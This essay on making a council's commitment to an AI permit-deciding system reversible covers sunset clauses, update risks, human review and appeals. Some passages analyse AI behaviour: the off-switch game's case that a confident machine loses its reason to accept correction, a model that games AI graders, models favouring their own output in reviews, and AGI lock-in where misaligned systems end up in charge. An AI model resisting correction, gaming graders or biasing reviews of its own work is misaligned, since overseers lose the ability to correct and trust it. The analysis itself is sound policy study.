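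According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, Texas has carried out 603 reviews. It has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and another 54 while moving or merging their work. About five in six reviews ended without an abolition of either kind, but the legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001. In two recent sessions, the process eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 people and businesses. However, the commission is describing its own success, and its figures don't show how many of these changes Texas would have made without the reviews.

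Ending an agency also doesn't always end its work. In 2025, the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire but moved the lottery to another department. Likewise, if the council dropped its AI system, it would still have to decide disputed permits.

The Texas commission won't take up individual complaints and can't override an agency's decisions. It keeps the overall arrangement reversible but not the decisions in individual cases, so it could not have helped the Weir Street resident with her flood map.

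The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects that special interests have used the sunset process to enlarge government. Because the legislature must pass a bill to continue an agency, that bill is a good place to add other provisions. If the council had to renew its AI system every two years, developers could use each renewal to ask for a change in how the system weighs daylight.

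### Surveillance powers with an end date

The USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It extended the other two, including a power to demand business records, four times between 2009 and 2011 without substantial changes. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using the records power to collect data on most Americans' phone calls. When that power came up for renewal in June 2015, it lapsed for a day before Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. The deadlines did little to prompt revision until the leak showed the public and many members of Congress how the government was using the power.

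Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. It used the 2024 renewal to make 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. But searches had already fallen by about half in 2023, before the renewal, and supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

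The next expiry came in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports that Congress extended the law by ten days and then, after a House vote of 261–111, until 12 June. A three-year renewal passed the House but stalled in the Senate. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, and the law lapsed the next day. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes a dispute that was only partly about surveillance. Some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement, but Democrats were also protesting against President Trump's choice of temporary intelligence director, and Trump later refused to approve a renewal without an unrelated election bill. The deadline forced Congress to vote on the law, but members could base their votes on issues other than whether the programme worked.

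The surveillance has continued despite the lapse. Orders already in force stay valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court that oversees the programme had already approved another year in March, so collection can go on until 17 March 2027. Roll Call reports that nobody has tested this in court since the lapse, but the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, points out that the same court enforced a similar clause against Yahoo in 2008. Members of both parties had warned of grave consequences before the lapse, but a month after it Congress was in no hurry to act, which Roll Call attributes partly to the continued collection.

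By November, supporters wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, before newly elected members took their seats. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, as warning that otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702". Congress had not decided by 18 November. The expiry has given critics more bargaining power than they would have had against a permanent law. But the supporters' plan would let them choose which Congress votes and put the renewal in a bill few members want to defeat.

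### What people lose when a rule expires

A sunset clause can end a rule that a majority wants. In March 2004, the US Senate voted 52–47 to extend a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons by adding the extension to another bill. That bill then failed, and the ban expired in September, whereas a permanent ban would have stayed in force after the same votes.

Expiry also makes planning harder, as Madison warned Jefferson. If the AI scheme ends in March, the Mill Lane homeowner may have paid for drawings expecting the AI to decide her application, only to have the officers decide it. Ranchordás (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, which gives people more certainty in the long run. That doesn't help someone with a pending application, but the council could let the system decide any application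 filed before the expiry date and send new ones to the officers.

Such a promise is a small survival clause, a provision that keeps obligations in force for a period after a party has left. A survival clause continues a commitment even after somebody has acted to end it, unlike a sunset clause, which ends a commitment if nobody acts.

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 has one of the longest sunset clauses. The treaty protects foreign investors in energy and lets them take governments to arbitration. A country can withdraw on a year's notice, but investments made before its withdrawal takes effect keep their protection for another 20 years. Italy left on 1 January 2016. In 2017, a British oil company, Rockhopper, brought a claim because Italy had refused to let it develop an offshore field, and in 2022 arbitrators awarded it about €190 million. A review committee annulled the award in 2025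 because of a problem with one arbitrator, not because the claim came too late.

France, Germany and Poland left the treaty in December 2023, Britain in April 2025 and the European Union in June 2025. Investments made in France before it left will keep their protection until 2043. The EU and most of its members have declared that investors from one member state can't use the treaty's arbitration clause against another, but the declaration doesn't remove the rights of investors from elsewhere, such as Japan.

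The period is this long because a company may need decades to recover the cost of a power station. Applicants for building permits need far less time, so the council's clause can set a much shorter period. Section 702's transition rule covers more than pending business, because agencies can keep collecting new messages after the law expires.

### A date, a retired model or a falling score

Expiry dates seem to be rare in recent laws on automated decisions. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets no expiry date on its general permission for such decisions. Utah's 2024 law on disclosing the use of generative AI was due to expire in May 2025 and was extended to July 2027, but it doesn't make any AI system's verdict binding. In Texas, the review of an agency before its expiry date must now cover how the agency oversees its AI systems and how those systems affect its work. An agency's expiry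 date can therefore bring its AI under review, even if no law sets a date for the AI itself.

A council could instead end its commitment when a specified event occurs, such as the end of a parliamentary term. Gangur (2025), in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, calls such clauses conditional and distinguishes them from clauses that fix a date. About a third of Israel's sunset clauses are conditional. Gangur ranks conditions by how reliably the public can learn that they have been met. A notice in an official register is the clearest, followed by a public authority's published statistics. He doubts that a law may depend on events outside public authority, such as a market price.

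A date is the easiest trigger to check and the hardest to manipulate, but it comes too early or too late for most faults. If the council renews the system for two years in March and a serious fault appears in April, the system won't come up for renewal for another 23 months.

The second possible trigger is the retirement or replacement of the exact model version the council named. This makes sense because the council's evidence concerns that version. But the supplier decides when to retire it, so the trigger depends on a private company, the kind of condition that worries Gangur. The supplier could also change the model without changing its name. The council could require notice of any change, officially publish the notice, and count the time to expiry from publication. An automatic update clause, which replaces the named version with its successor without a fresh decision, would defeat this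 trigger.

A measured fall in performance is the most attractive trigger because it responds to actual mistakes, but it is also the hardest to get right. Suppose outside planners check 50 verdicts a year, and the commitment ends if they find five or more errors. A system that is wrong 5% of the time would fail this test by chance about one year in ten. If its error rate doubled to 10%, the test would still miss the change about 43% of the time. Checking all 200 verdicts and ending the commitment at 15 errors would bring both risks below 10%, but it would cost four times as much. A test for decline would also miss a system that had undervalued daylight from the first day, so the council would need a minimum standard as well.

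The council could use all three triggers and act on whichever comes first. A performance test will sometimes give a false alarm, so a failed test should probably suspend the system and force a vote, while the date should end the commitment outright.

### Who decides on Monday?

Suppose the council's resolution expires on 28 February 2031. About four disputed permit applications arrive every week, and the officers who used to decide them have retired. If it takes 18 months to hire and train replacements, about 300 will be waiting by the time they start. Even councillors who distrust the system would probably vote to renew the resolution. The supplier would know this and could raise its price.

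Congress faces a version of this problem. Six days before Section 702 expired, two Senate committee chairs asked the secretary of state to have the intelligence agencies work out which information they might lose and how else they could get it. The agencies have an older procedure, applying to the court for each target, but they had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, and the court could hardly consider that many individually. An expiry date gives the council a real choice only if people keep deciding some permits while the system is running.

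The council also needs a review it can trust. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, writing about emergency laws, treats reviews as central to whether sunset clauses work. Texas starts with an agency's account of itself but doesn't stop there, and the council should likewise treat the designated model's self-assessment as only a starting point. The system could usefully report how many cases it decided and how quickly. But if it gives daylight too little weight, it will probably repeat that error when the council asks it whether last year's approvals were correct, and so endorse them. A newer model from the same supplier might do the same.

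Reviewers can get better evidence from outside the system. They could visit the kitchens next to newly built third storeys and measure the light. This would test only approvals, because refused storeys aren't built. To test refusals, other planners would need to decide a sample of them afresh without seeing the system's verdicts. Planners from another county would be a better choice than the council's own officers, who know the area best but could lose their jobs if the system is renewed.

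## Does lock-in become more or less dangerous as models improve?

As models improve, the council becomes less likely to need to reverse its commitment, but reversing it also becomes harder. A better model gives fewer wrong verdicts, so fewer residents have reason to complain. But the version the council named becomes more outdated each year, the officers who could check its verdicts move to other jobs, and AI systems become more capable of enforcing whatever rules people give them.

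Faster progress also makes it more harmful to be stuck with an old model. An automatic update clause prevents this, but the council then no longer chooses which model it obeys, and each update binds it to a new one that nobody in the city has examined.

### Five years of permits

An example with invented figures shows how these effects compare. Suppose the council's officers make 20 errors a year on disputed permits, or 100 over five years. The model the council designates makes 16 a year, or 80 over five years. Its supplier releases a better version each year, and a council that always used the latest one would make 16, 13, 10, 7 and 4 errors, for a total of 50. In the fifth year, a council still using the original model would make four times as many errors as one using the newest.

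But each switch could introduce a hidden fault, such as misreading the flood risk of basement flats. Suppose each of the four switches has a 5% chance of doing so, and a fault causes 80 errors before somebody finds it and the council corrects it. Each switch then adds an average of four errors (5% of 80), which brings the total for automatic updating to 66. The council could instead test each new version before adopting it. If the staff time and delay count as two errors per switch, the total is 58 when the tests catch every fault. When they catch half, it is 66, the same as without testing.

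Now suppose the people who used to review verdicts have left, so a fault lasts longer and causes 160 errors. The total for automatic updating is then 82, which is worse than never updating.

| Policy over five years | Expected errors if a fault costs 80 | Expected errors if reviewers have gone and a fault costs 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers decide | 100 | No officers left to do it |
| Never update | 80 | 80 |
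| Update automatically | 66 | 82 |
| Update after tests that catch half of faults | 66 | 74 |
| Update after tests that catch every fault | 58 | 58 |

Testing is worthwhile if it prevents more errors than the two it adds. The tests must catch more than half of all faults if each fault causes 80 errors, but only a quarter if each causes 160. The council therefore needs its tests most after it has lost the people best able to design them.

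Results would vary widely around these averages. The chance of at least one faulty switch in four is about 19%, so a council that updates automatically has roughly a four in five chance of making only 50 errors. Otherwise it makes at least 130, or at least 210 if it no longer has reviewers, and both figures are worse than the officers' 100. A council that asked its neighbours how automatic updating had worked for them would mostly hear good reports.

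The institution might do better to update less often. Suppose it keeps the first model for two years, uses the third year's version for the next two, and switches again for the fifth. It would make 56 errors, not counting any caused by faults, and face two risky switches instead of four. Without any testing, the expected total is 64 errors if a fault adds 80, and 72 if it adds 160, both lower than with automatic updating. This assumes that a bigger jump between versions is no more likely to hide a fault, which may be wrong.

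The example also understates the old model's errors by holding them at 16 a year. Building methods and flood maps change, and a model that isn't updated to reflect those changes will get worse at the job. If its errors rose by one a year, never updating would lead to 90 errors in total, and automatic updating would be the better choice even with no reviewers.

Faults might also become rarer as models improve. If the chance of a fault at each switch halved to 2.5% while the errors each fault caused doubled to 160, the average loss would stay at four errors a switch. But the council would have had less practice in dealing with faults when one of these larger ones came.

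### Hidden changes in a new version

Hidden faults are a real risk, although nobody has measured that risk for building permits. SecureBio, which tests AI systems for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with its outer safety filters disabled, that rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. Earlier models tested under similar conditions had behaved differently. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full safeguards had refused them all throughout.

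SecureBio delivered its first findings four days after it got access, so a good test can be quick. But it could tell that something had been lost only because it had earlier models' results for comparison. A general measure of capability would not have been enough, because the model still did very well on SecureBio's biology benchmarks. The council would likewise need a fixed set of old permit files, with answers that planners had agreed on, to run through every new version.

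A new version can also be more capable but less suitable. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews new models, writes that one system can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what a user wants. He adds that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will reward. This is one commentator's judgment, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative. Such a model might assess a homeowner's muddled application less well than the model it replaced, and an automatic update clause would adopt it anyway because its version number was higher.

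### The supplier's calendar

The council may not be able to keep its old model, because suppliers retire models on their own schedules. Anthropic promises in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, in January 2026. OpenAI gave developers a preview of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, announced in April that it would withdraw the preview, and did so in July. If each model lasted 22 months, the supplier would retire five during a ten-year promise.

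Sixty days is too short for the council to test a successor on new cases, because at 200 disputed permits a year only about 33 would arrive in that time. The council would have to test it on old files, which it should have ready before the notice comes. If retirement also ends the commitment, as in one of the expiry triggers described earlier, the council needs people who can take over within the same sixty days.

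Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That could help a court or council rerun a disputed verdict years later, after the model has been retired, but preserving a model doesn't oblige the company to keep running it for customers.

The council could avoid depending on the supplier's schedule by choosing a model whose weights anybody can download and running it on its own computers. No company could then withdraw the model or quietly alter it. But nothing would force the council to reconsider the model either, and it could still be using the same version in 2040 because nobody had made replacing it a priority.

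### What a way out is worth

Economists have a way to value the freedom to change course. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value as wilderness is uncertain and development can't be reversed. They showed that when better information is on its way, leaving the land alone and keeping the option to build later has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits misses. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year, showing that decision makers who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible options too often. Neither result assumes that decision makers dislike risk.

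Suppose the council can sign an unbreakable ten-year contract for an AI system, or the same contract with a right to leave after the first year. The council thinks the system has a 60% chance of saving $100,000 a year and a 40% chance of costing $100,000 a year, and one year of use will show which. On average, the unbreakable contract is worth $200,000 (60% of $1 million minus 40% of $1 million), so it looks like a good deal.

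With the right to leave, the first year is worth $20,000 on average. If the system proves good, which has a 60% chance, the council keeps it for nine more years and gains another $900,000. If it proves bad, the council leaves. The contract is now worth $560,000 (20,000 plus 60% of 900,000). The extra $360,000 is the option value, which is the most the council should pay for the exit clause.

The council's position differs from Arrow and Fisher's case in two ways. In their case, information arrives whether or not anybody builds. A council that waits will learn how other cities' systems perform, but it will learn little about how a system would treat Mill Lane until it tries one. Waiting also leads to four extra errors a year in the permit figures. Option value is therefore a better argument for a commitment the council can leave than for having no system.

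The option is worth more when the council can't predict how fast models will improve, and at present it can't. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. One measure was how much computing power a model saved compared with a human expert who reached the same score. By that measure, the best models' advantage doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and about every three months after that. Measured by final scores, performance doubled every 14.6 months, with no break in the trend. Over two years, the slower rate gives fewer than two doublings and the faster one gives eight. Permit decisions may follow neither trend, so a council that sets its contract length by a forecast is taking a considerable risk.

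### Can a newer model do the checking?

If human reviewers are expensive, the council might ask a newer model to check the older one's verdicts. But many of those verdicts depend on whether something is reasonable, and current models have an uneven record on judgments that nobody can check against an outcome.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with experience in the field had scored 135 proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did no better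 than chance.

Strong results on other tests did little to predict results on this one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test is a poor way to rank the models.

Some of the models' mistakes would matter a good deal in a permit office. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question printed above it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points. A council could copy both remedies by running each comparison in both orders and leaving distracting material out of the file, but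 it would first have to know which material was distracting.

The human figure of 77% applies only to clear cases that people had already discussed. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them. For the council, a single planner reading verdicts alone might therefore be a weak check, and two planners who argue about them might be a better one.

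Models do much better when they can use results to correct their mistakes. In Sherburn's eight tasks, a model proposed experiments, saw the results and tried again. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's score with less than half the computing power, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but they mostly failed to choose better questions. A permit system might likewise become very good at calculating the shadow a third storey casts long before it becomes good at deciding how much shadow a neighbour should have to accept.

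A high score on general tests also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular office's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own office, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. Suppose the council hires outside planners to decide 50 old cases again, then asks its system whose decisions were better. A system with the same preference would tend to choose its own decisions even when the planners' were better, and the council would record a successful review. Hiding who made each decision might not help, because a model may recognise its own reasoning and style.

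### Paying people to find less and less

Human review looks like worse value each year the model improves. Suppose a reviewer costs $80,000 a year and catches every ordinary error. In the first year of the permit example, she finds 16, at $5,000 each. In the fifth year she finds four, at $20,000 each, and a finance committee will ask why the council still employs her. By then, her main value is in catching a fault that probably won't happen. In the permit figures, reviewers prevent an average of 16 errors over five years under automatic updating, but they prevent none in four out of every five such periods.

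A reviewer who stays may also lose her skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. But these were experienced doctors who still did the procedure every day, whereas a planning officer who only reads finished verdicts would get much less practice.

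Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that such losses are self-reinforcing. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as slow and costly, so they skip it. Each time, they lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge an AI system's decisions, which makes skipping deliberation again more sensible. Below some threshold, rebuilding costs more than any institution will spend. People keep their votes and formal authority but can no longer use them to much effect. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep applying the values people held when they set the systems up.

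Sahoo simulated this process and found that institutions reached the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Combining rights to contest decisions with rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems delayed this to 25 to 35 years but did not prevent it. These numbers come from equations Sahoo chose, not from data on real institutions, so they should carry little weight as a forecast. The model also seems too pessimistic about recovery, since organisations sometimes rebuild lost skills, usually after a scandal. But the sequence is plausible, and it could happen without anybody behaving badly.

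Sahoo's remedy is deliberate inefficiency, in which institutions would reserve some decisions for people and protect the budget for it, because the ability to deliberate fades without use. The council could have officers decide 30 of its 200 disputed permits a year. On the invented figures, the officers would make about three errors in those 30 cases, compared with 2.4 for the model in the first year and 0.6 in the fifth. The practice therefore adds more errors as the model improves, and they fall on the homeowners whose cases go to officers. Officers could instead decide 30 cases privately while the system's verdicts take effect. That would harm nobody, but people may not try as hard when they know their answer changes nothing.

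### When would a machine accept correction?

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell examined a related question in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), using a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action that may help or harm the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Its goal is to do what is good for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

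Let U be the value of the action to the person. Acting at once is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth zero. If the person always allows helpful actions and stops harmful ones, waiting for their decision is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off, and it is greater than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. So a robot that is uncertain about U and trusts the person's judgment has a reason to leave its off switch alone, which it would lose if it became certain.

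But people make mistakes. Suppose a right approval is worth 10, a wrong one −10 and a rejection 0, and the machine is right with probability p. Acting at once is then worth 10(2p − 1). If the person judges correctly with probability q, whether or not the machine is right, deferring is worth 10(p + q − 1), which is better only when q exceeds p. A machine that is 60% sure should defer to anyone who is right more than 60% of the time, but one that is 95% sure should defer only to someone who is right more than 95% of the time. The reason to accept correction therefore weakens as better models raise p and people's lack of practice lowers q.

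The case for a human check weakens much less where mistakes do great harm. Suppose a right decision to demolish is still worth 10 but a wrong one does 90 worth of harm. A machine with 95% confidence that demolition is right should then defer to a person who is right only 68% of the time. As models improve, even a rather poor human check therefore stays worthwhile for a Georgian terrace long after it has stopped being worthwhile for a garage.

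The off-switch game is theoretical and doesn't describe how today's language models work, since developers don't build them by specifying a goal and a set of probabilities. The game also assumes that the machine's confidence is justified, and a machine that is wrongly 95% sure will resist correction when it needs it. In a permit office, a clerk can cancel a verdict whatever the model computes. But councillors make the same calculation when they decide whether to keep funding an override, and they may stop once they are confident enough in the model's verdicts.

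### Rules that enforce themselves

Constitutions and other entrenched commitments have so far depended on people, who die, change their minds and disobey orders. Elster doubted that a society could truly bind itself, because it has almost nobody outside itself to hold it to a promise. Advanced AI could supply that outsider. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that it could keep an institution faithful to its original rules for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Their argument has five steps:

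1. Store the rules in a mind. A written constitution can't answer questions about cases its authors never imagined. An AI system that had discussed thousands of such cases with the authors could.
2. Copy it. If an institution keeps several copies and compares them, the chance that random damage alters most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Keeping them on different continents protects them from anything short of a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack.
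3. Replace the staff. Governments rely on soldiers and officials who have aims of their own, and some have fallen when their own guards turned against them. AI systems that shared the institution's goal would not do that.
4. Check for drift. A system that works in the world has to learn, and learning may alter its goals. The institution could start up an untouched copy of the original, tell it the facts of a hard case and follow its judgment. It could also reset its working systems often and have the originals supervise them.
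5. Keep rivals weak. An institution that already had most of the world's military and economic power could watch anyone who might build a comparable force.

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares the fourth step to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, and treating their answers as decisive. Jefferson would presumably have objected, because he thought every law should expire after nineteen years.

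*AGI and Lock-in* argues that this kind of lock-in would be feasible, but doesn't claim that it is likely. It presents the steps on storing rules and resisting attack as solid, and the steps on giving AI systems the right goals and keeping those goals stable as less certain. Developers don't yet know how to do that reliably. The paper argues that such an institution would only need to solve an easier version of the problem, because its AI systems wouldn't have to be smarter than people and, if it had no serious rivals, could be slow and expensive. If nobody solves even that version, the paper predicts that misaligned AI systems will end up in charge.

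Drift is harder to define than to detect. Suppose the original copy is restarted after two centuries and must judge a dispute about things that did not exist when it was trained. Somebody must first explain the world to it, and the explanation may decide the answer. The order effects in *TASTE* are a small present-day example. The paper suggests giving many copies different briefings and comparing their conclusions, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. If some argument regularly led the copies to abandon the founding rules, an institution that feared drift could forbid its systems to consider that argument, or even stop all philosophical inquiry. The institution would then be very stable but have no institutional corrigibility, because it would have prevented itself from hearing a well-founded objection.

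The fifth step assumes a single dominant power. A reader of Forethought's summary asks what would happen if several such institutions held conflicting values. They might compete, and those that adapted might outlast those that stayed faithful to their founders. *AGI and Lock-in* leaves that case largely open, arguing only that a large enough part of the world could create a dominant institution if it wanted to.

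History gives the argument only limited support. The paper lists the forces that have ended past regimes, including invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and revolt, and argues that AGI could weaken each of them. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer if people did not age. Regimes spared one cause of collapse may still fall to another.

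A city council has no army, and a state legislature can overrule it, so most of this argument does not apply to it, but the parts about storage and interpretation do. A council could keep its original model and use it to check whether each successor decides cases the same way. This would catch some of the hidden faults in the permit example. It would also flag every improvement as a possible fault, so a successor that corrected how the original weighed daylight would fail the test.

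Lock-in could also happen without anyone voting for permanence. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution could become stable gradually, by first securing itself for a few decades and then using that time to extend its life further. A council could do something similar by accident, through a series of steps that each had a sensible reason. It might adopt the system for two years, renew it, lay off the officers, use the old model to approve the new one, and finally let the verdicts enter the permit register directly.

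People may want some things to last, such as the right to vote, so stability isn't itself a problem. The paper suggests that an institution could resist all change except from sources its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An AI system could enforce residents' right to repeal the permit scheme as firmly as it enforced the scheme's verdicts, but residents would still need someone who could tell them whether to use that right.

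## Which exit, appeal and revision mechanisms could hold?

A good safeguard would let the Weir Street resident correct the verdict that relied on a withdrawn flood map, without helping the donor with his extension. No mechanism does this perfectly. Anyone with the power to correct a verdict may come under pressure to change a right one or leave a wrong one alone. So it matters who can trigger each mechanism, as well as what it does.

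### Who should hear an appeal?

An appeal corrects only the mistakes that somebody contests, and it gives people who deserved to lose another chance to win.

Suppose the system gets 16 of its 200 verdicts wrong, and the losing side appeals 40 verdicts, 12 wrong and 28 right. The council could send these appeals to three planners from another county, who decide by majority, to a different AI model, or to a mixed panel. On the mixed panel, one planner and the different model decide separately, and a second planner settles any disagreement.

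Suppose each planner is right 80% of the time, and the different model is as accurate overall as the council's system but repeats half of the system's mistakes. The model would then correct six of the 12 wrong verdicts and wrongly overturn about 4% of the right ones.

| Who hears the appeal | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Errors left (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 16 |
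| Three planners | 10.8 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| A different model | 6 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| Mixed panel | 9.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 |

The mixed panel does about as well as three planners, but planners read about 52 files in total instead of 120. Its performance depends on how many mistakes the two models share. If the different model repeated all of the system's mistakes, it would correct nothing on its own, and the mixed panel would leave about nine errors. Planners may share mistakes too, since a misleading file misleads most people who read it. Real panels would therefore probably correct fewer verdicts than these.

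*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) suggests limiting shared errors among AI agents that do scientific research by choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and by recording each judgment before the reviewers see one another's. The council can also measure the overlap in errors by running both models on old files with agreed answers and counting the mistakes they share.

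Either the applicant or an affected neighbour should be able to appeal. A developer with a lawyer will appeal far more often than a neighbour without one, so a flat fee that the council refunds to anyone who wins would be fairer than a bond. If the council picks the planners on the panel, the donor can lobby for friendly ones, so drawing the planners by lot from several counties would be safer.

### What may a reviewer overturn?

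The council also has to decide how much power to give the appeal panel. The panel could be allowed to replace any verdict it disagrees with, or only verdicts it can show broke a rule. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compared these two kinds of authority using AI reviewers.

In each of 96 invented tasks, an AI agent chose one of seven policies for a group. It had to respect a limit that protected one member, and then find the policy that best suited the whole group. Another AI model reviewed the choice and recommended a policy. Ali gave the reviewer three versions of every task. The agent had made the best choice in one, broken the limit in another, and respected the limit but chosen poorly in the third.

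Ali then applied two rules to the same recommendation. Under broad override, the recommendation took effect whenever software could read it. Under an "evidence gate", it took effect only if the reviewer had also filled in a record, which software checked against the data, proving that the agent's choice broke the limit and that the replacement did not. Since the reviewer's answer was the same under both rules, any difference in the results came from the reviewer's authority, not its ability.

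Under broad override, the two reviewers, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, each replaced 85 of the 96 best choices with worse ones. Both are small models that anyone can download. The evidence gate blocked all of those changes, but it also blocked some improvements, because a reviewer can't prove a violation when the agent has merely chosen poorly. Ali repeated the test with 96 tasks about choosing public projects within a budget, and the gate blocked many more improvements. The table shows, in percentage points, how much replacing broad override with the gate changed how often the final choice was the best one.

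| Task and reviewer | Agent chose the best | Agent broke the limit | Agent obeyed but chose poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group policy, Qwen | +88.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Group policy, Mistral | +88.5 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Public projects, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Public projects, Mistral | +40.6 | 0 | −87.5 |

Which rule is better depends on p, the share of the agent's original choices within the limit that were already the best. For Mistral on public projects, the gate does better if 40.6p > 87.5(1 − p), which means p must exceed 68%. The threshold for Qwen on the same tasks is 46%. On the group-policy tasks, it is below 7% for both models because the reviewers rarely improved anything.

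A system that is right in 184 of a council's 200 cases, or 92%, is well above all these thresholds. But people appeal selectively, and in the example above only 28 of the 40 appealed verdicts were right, or 70%, which barely clears the highest threshold. So the case for demanding proof is strong if a reviewer checks every verdict, but much weaker if the reviewer sees only the appealed ones and judges them well.

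Telling the reviewer that it may leave a choice alone is not a reliable substitute for limiting its power. In a further test, Ali let the models retain, replace or escalate each choice, and neither model escalated any. Qwen kept all 48 of the best choices, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 of the best choices with worse ones.

These were small models choosing from tidy tables, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would review a planning file. The reasoning about authority applies more widely. An evidence gate would let through the Weir Street resident's objection about the withdrawn map, but not a planner's view that the system undervalues daylight. Ali notes that a gate with an incomplete rule can preserve the wrong objective very reliably. Ali also suggests, but did not test, that a reviewer could correct provable violations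 on its own and pass matters of judgment to a person or another vote.

An evidence gate shifts pressure onto whoever produces the evidence. The donor who can no longer win by pleading can still commission a favorable survey. The council should therefore accept evidence only from bodies that neither side pays, such as the water authority.

### Overrides at a price

An override lets councillors reject a verdict for any reason, which makes it the most flexible safeguard and the easiest to abuse. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise for central banks. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. It can overrule the banker, but incurs a penalty when it does.

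Geraats (2005), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, sets out a version of this logic that is easy to follow in symbols. Let b be the inflation rate the bank would choose, g the rate the government wants, and C the cost to the government of overruling the bank, for instance in lost votes. Accepting the bank's rate costs the government ½(b − g)². It therefore overrules only if

½(b − g)² > C

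which means that the two rates must differ by more than √(2C).

Suppose C is 2, so the government accepts a difference of up to two percentage points. If it wants 4% inflation and the bank wants 3%, the bank sets 3%. In a crisis the government might want 5% and the bank 2%. The difference of three points would give the government a loss of 4.5, which is more than C, so it would overrule the bank. But the bank foresees this and chooses 3%, which is just close enough for the government to accept. The government therefore never has to overrule, and the bank acts independently except in extreme times, when it gives way.

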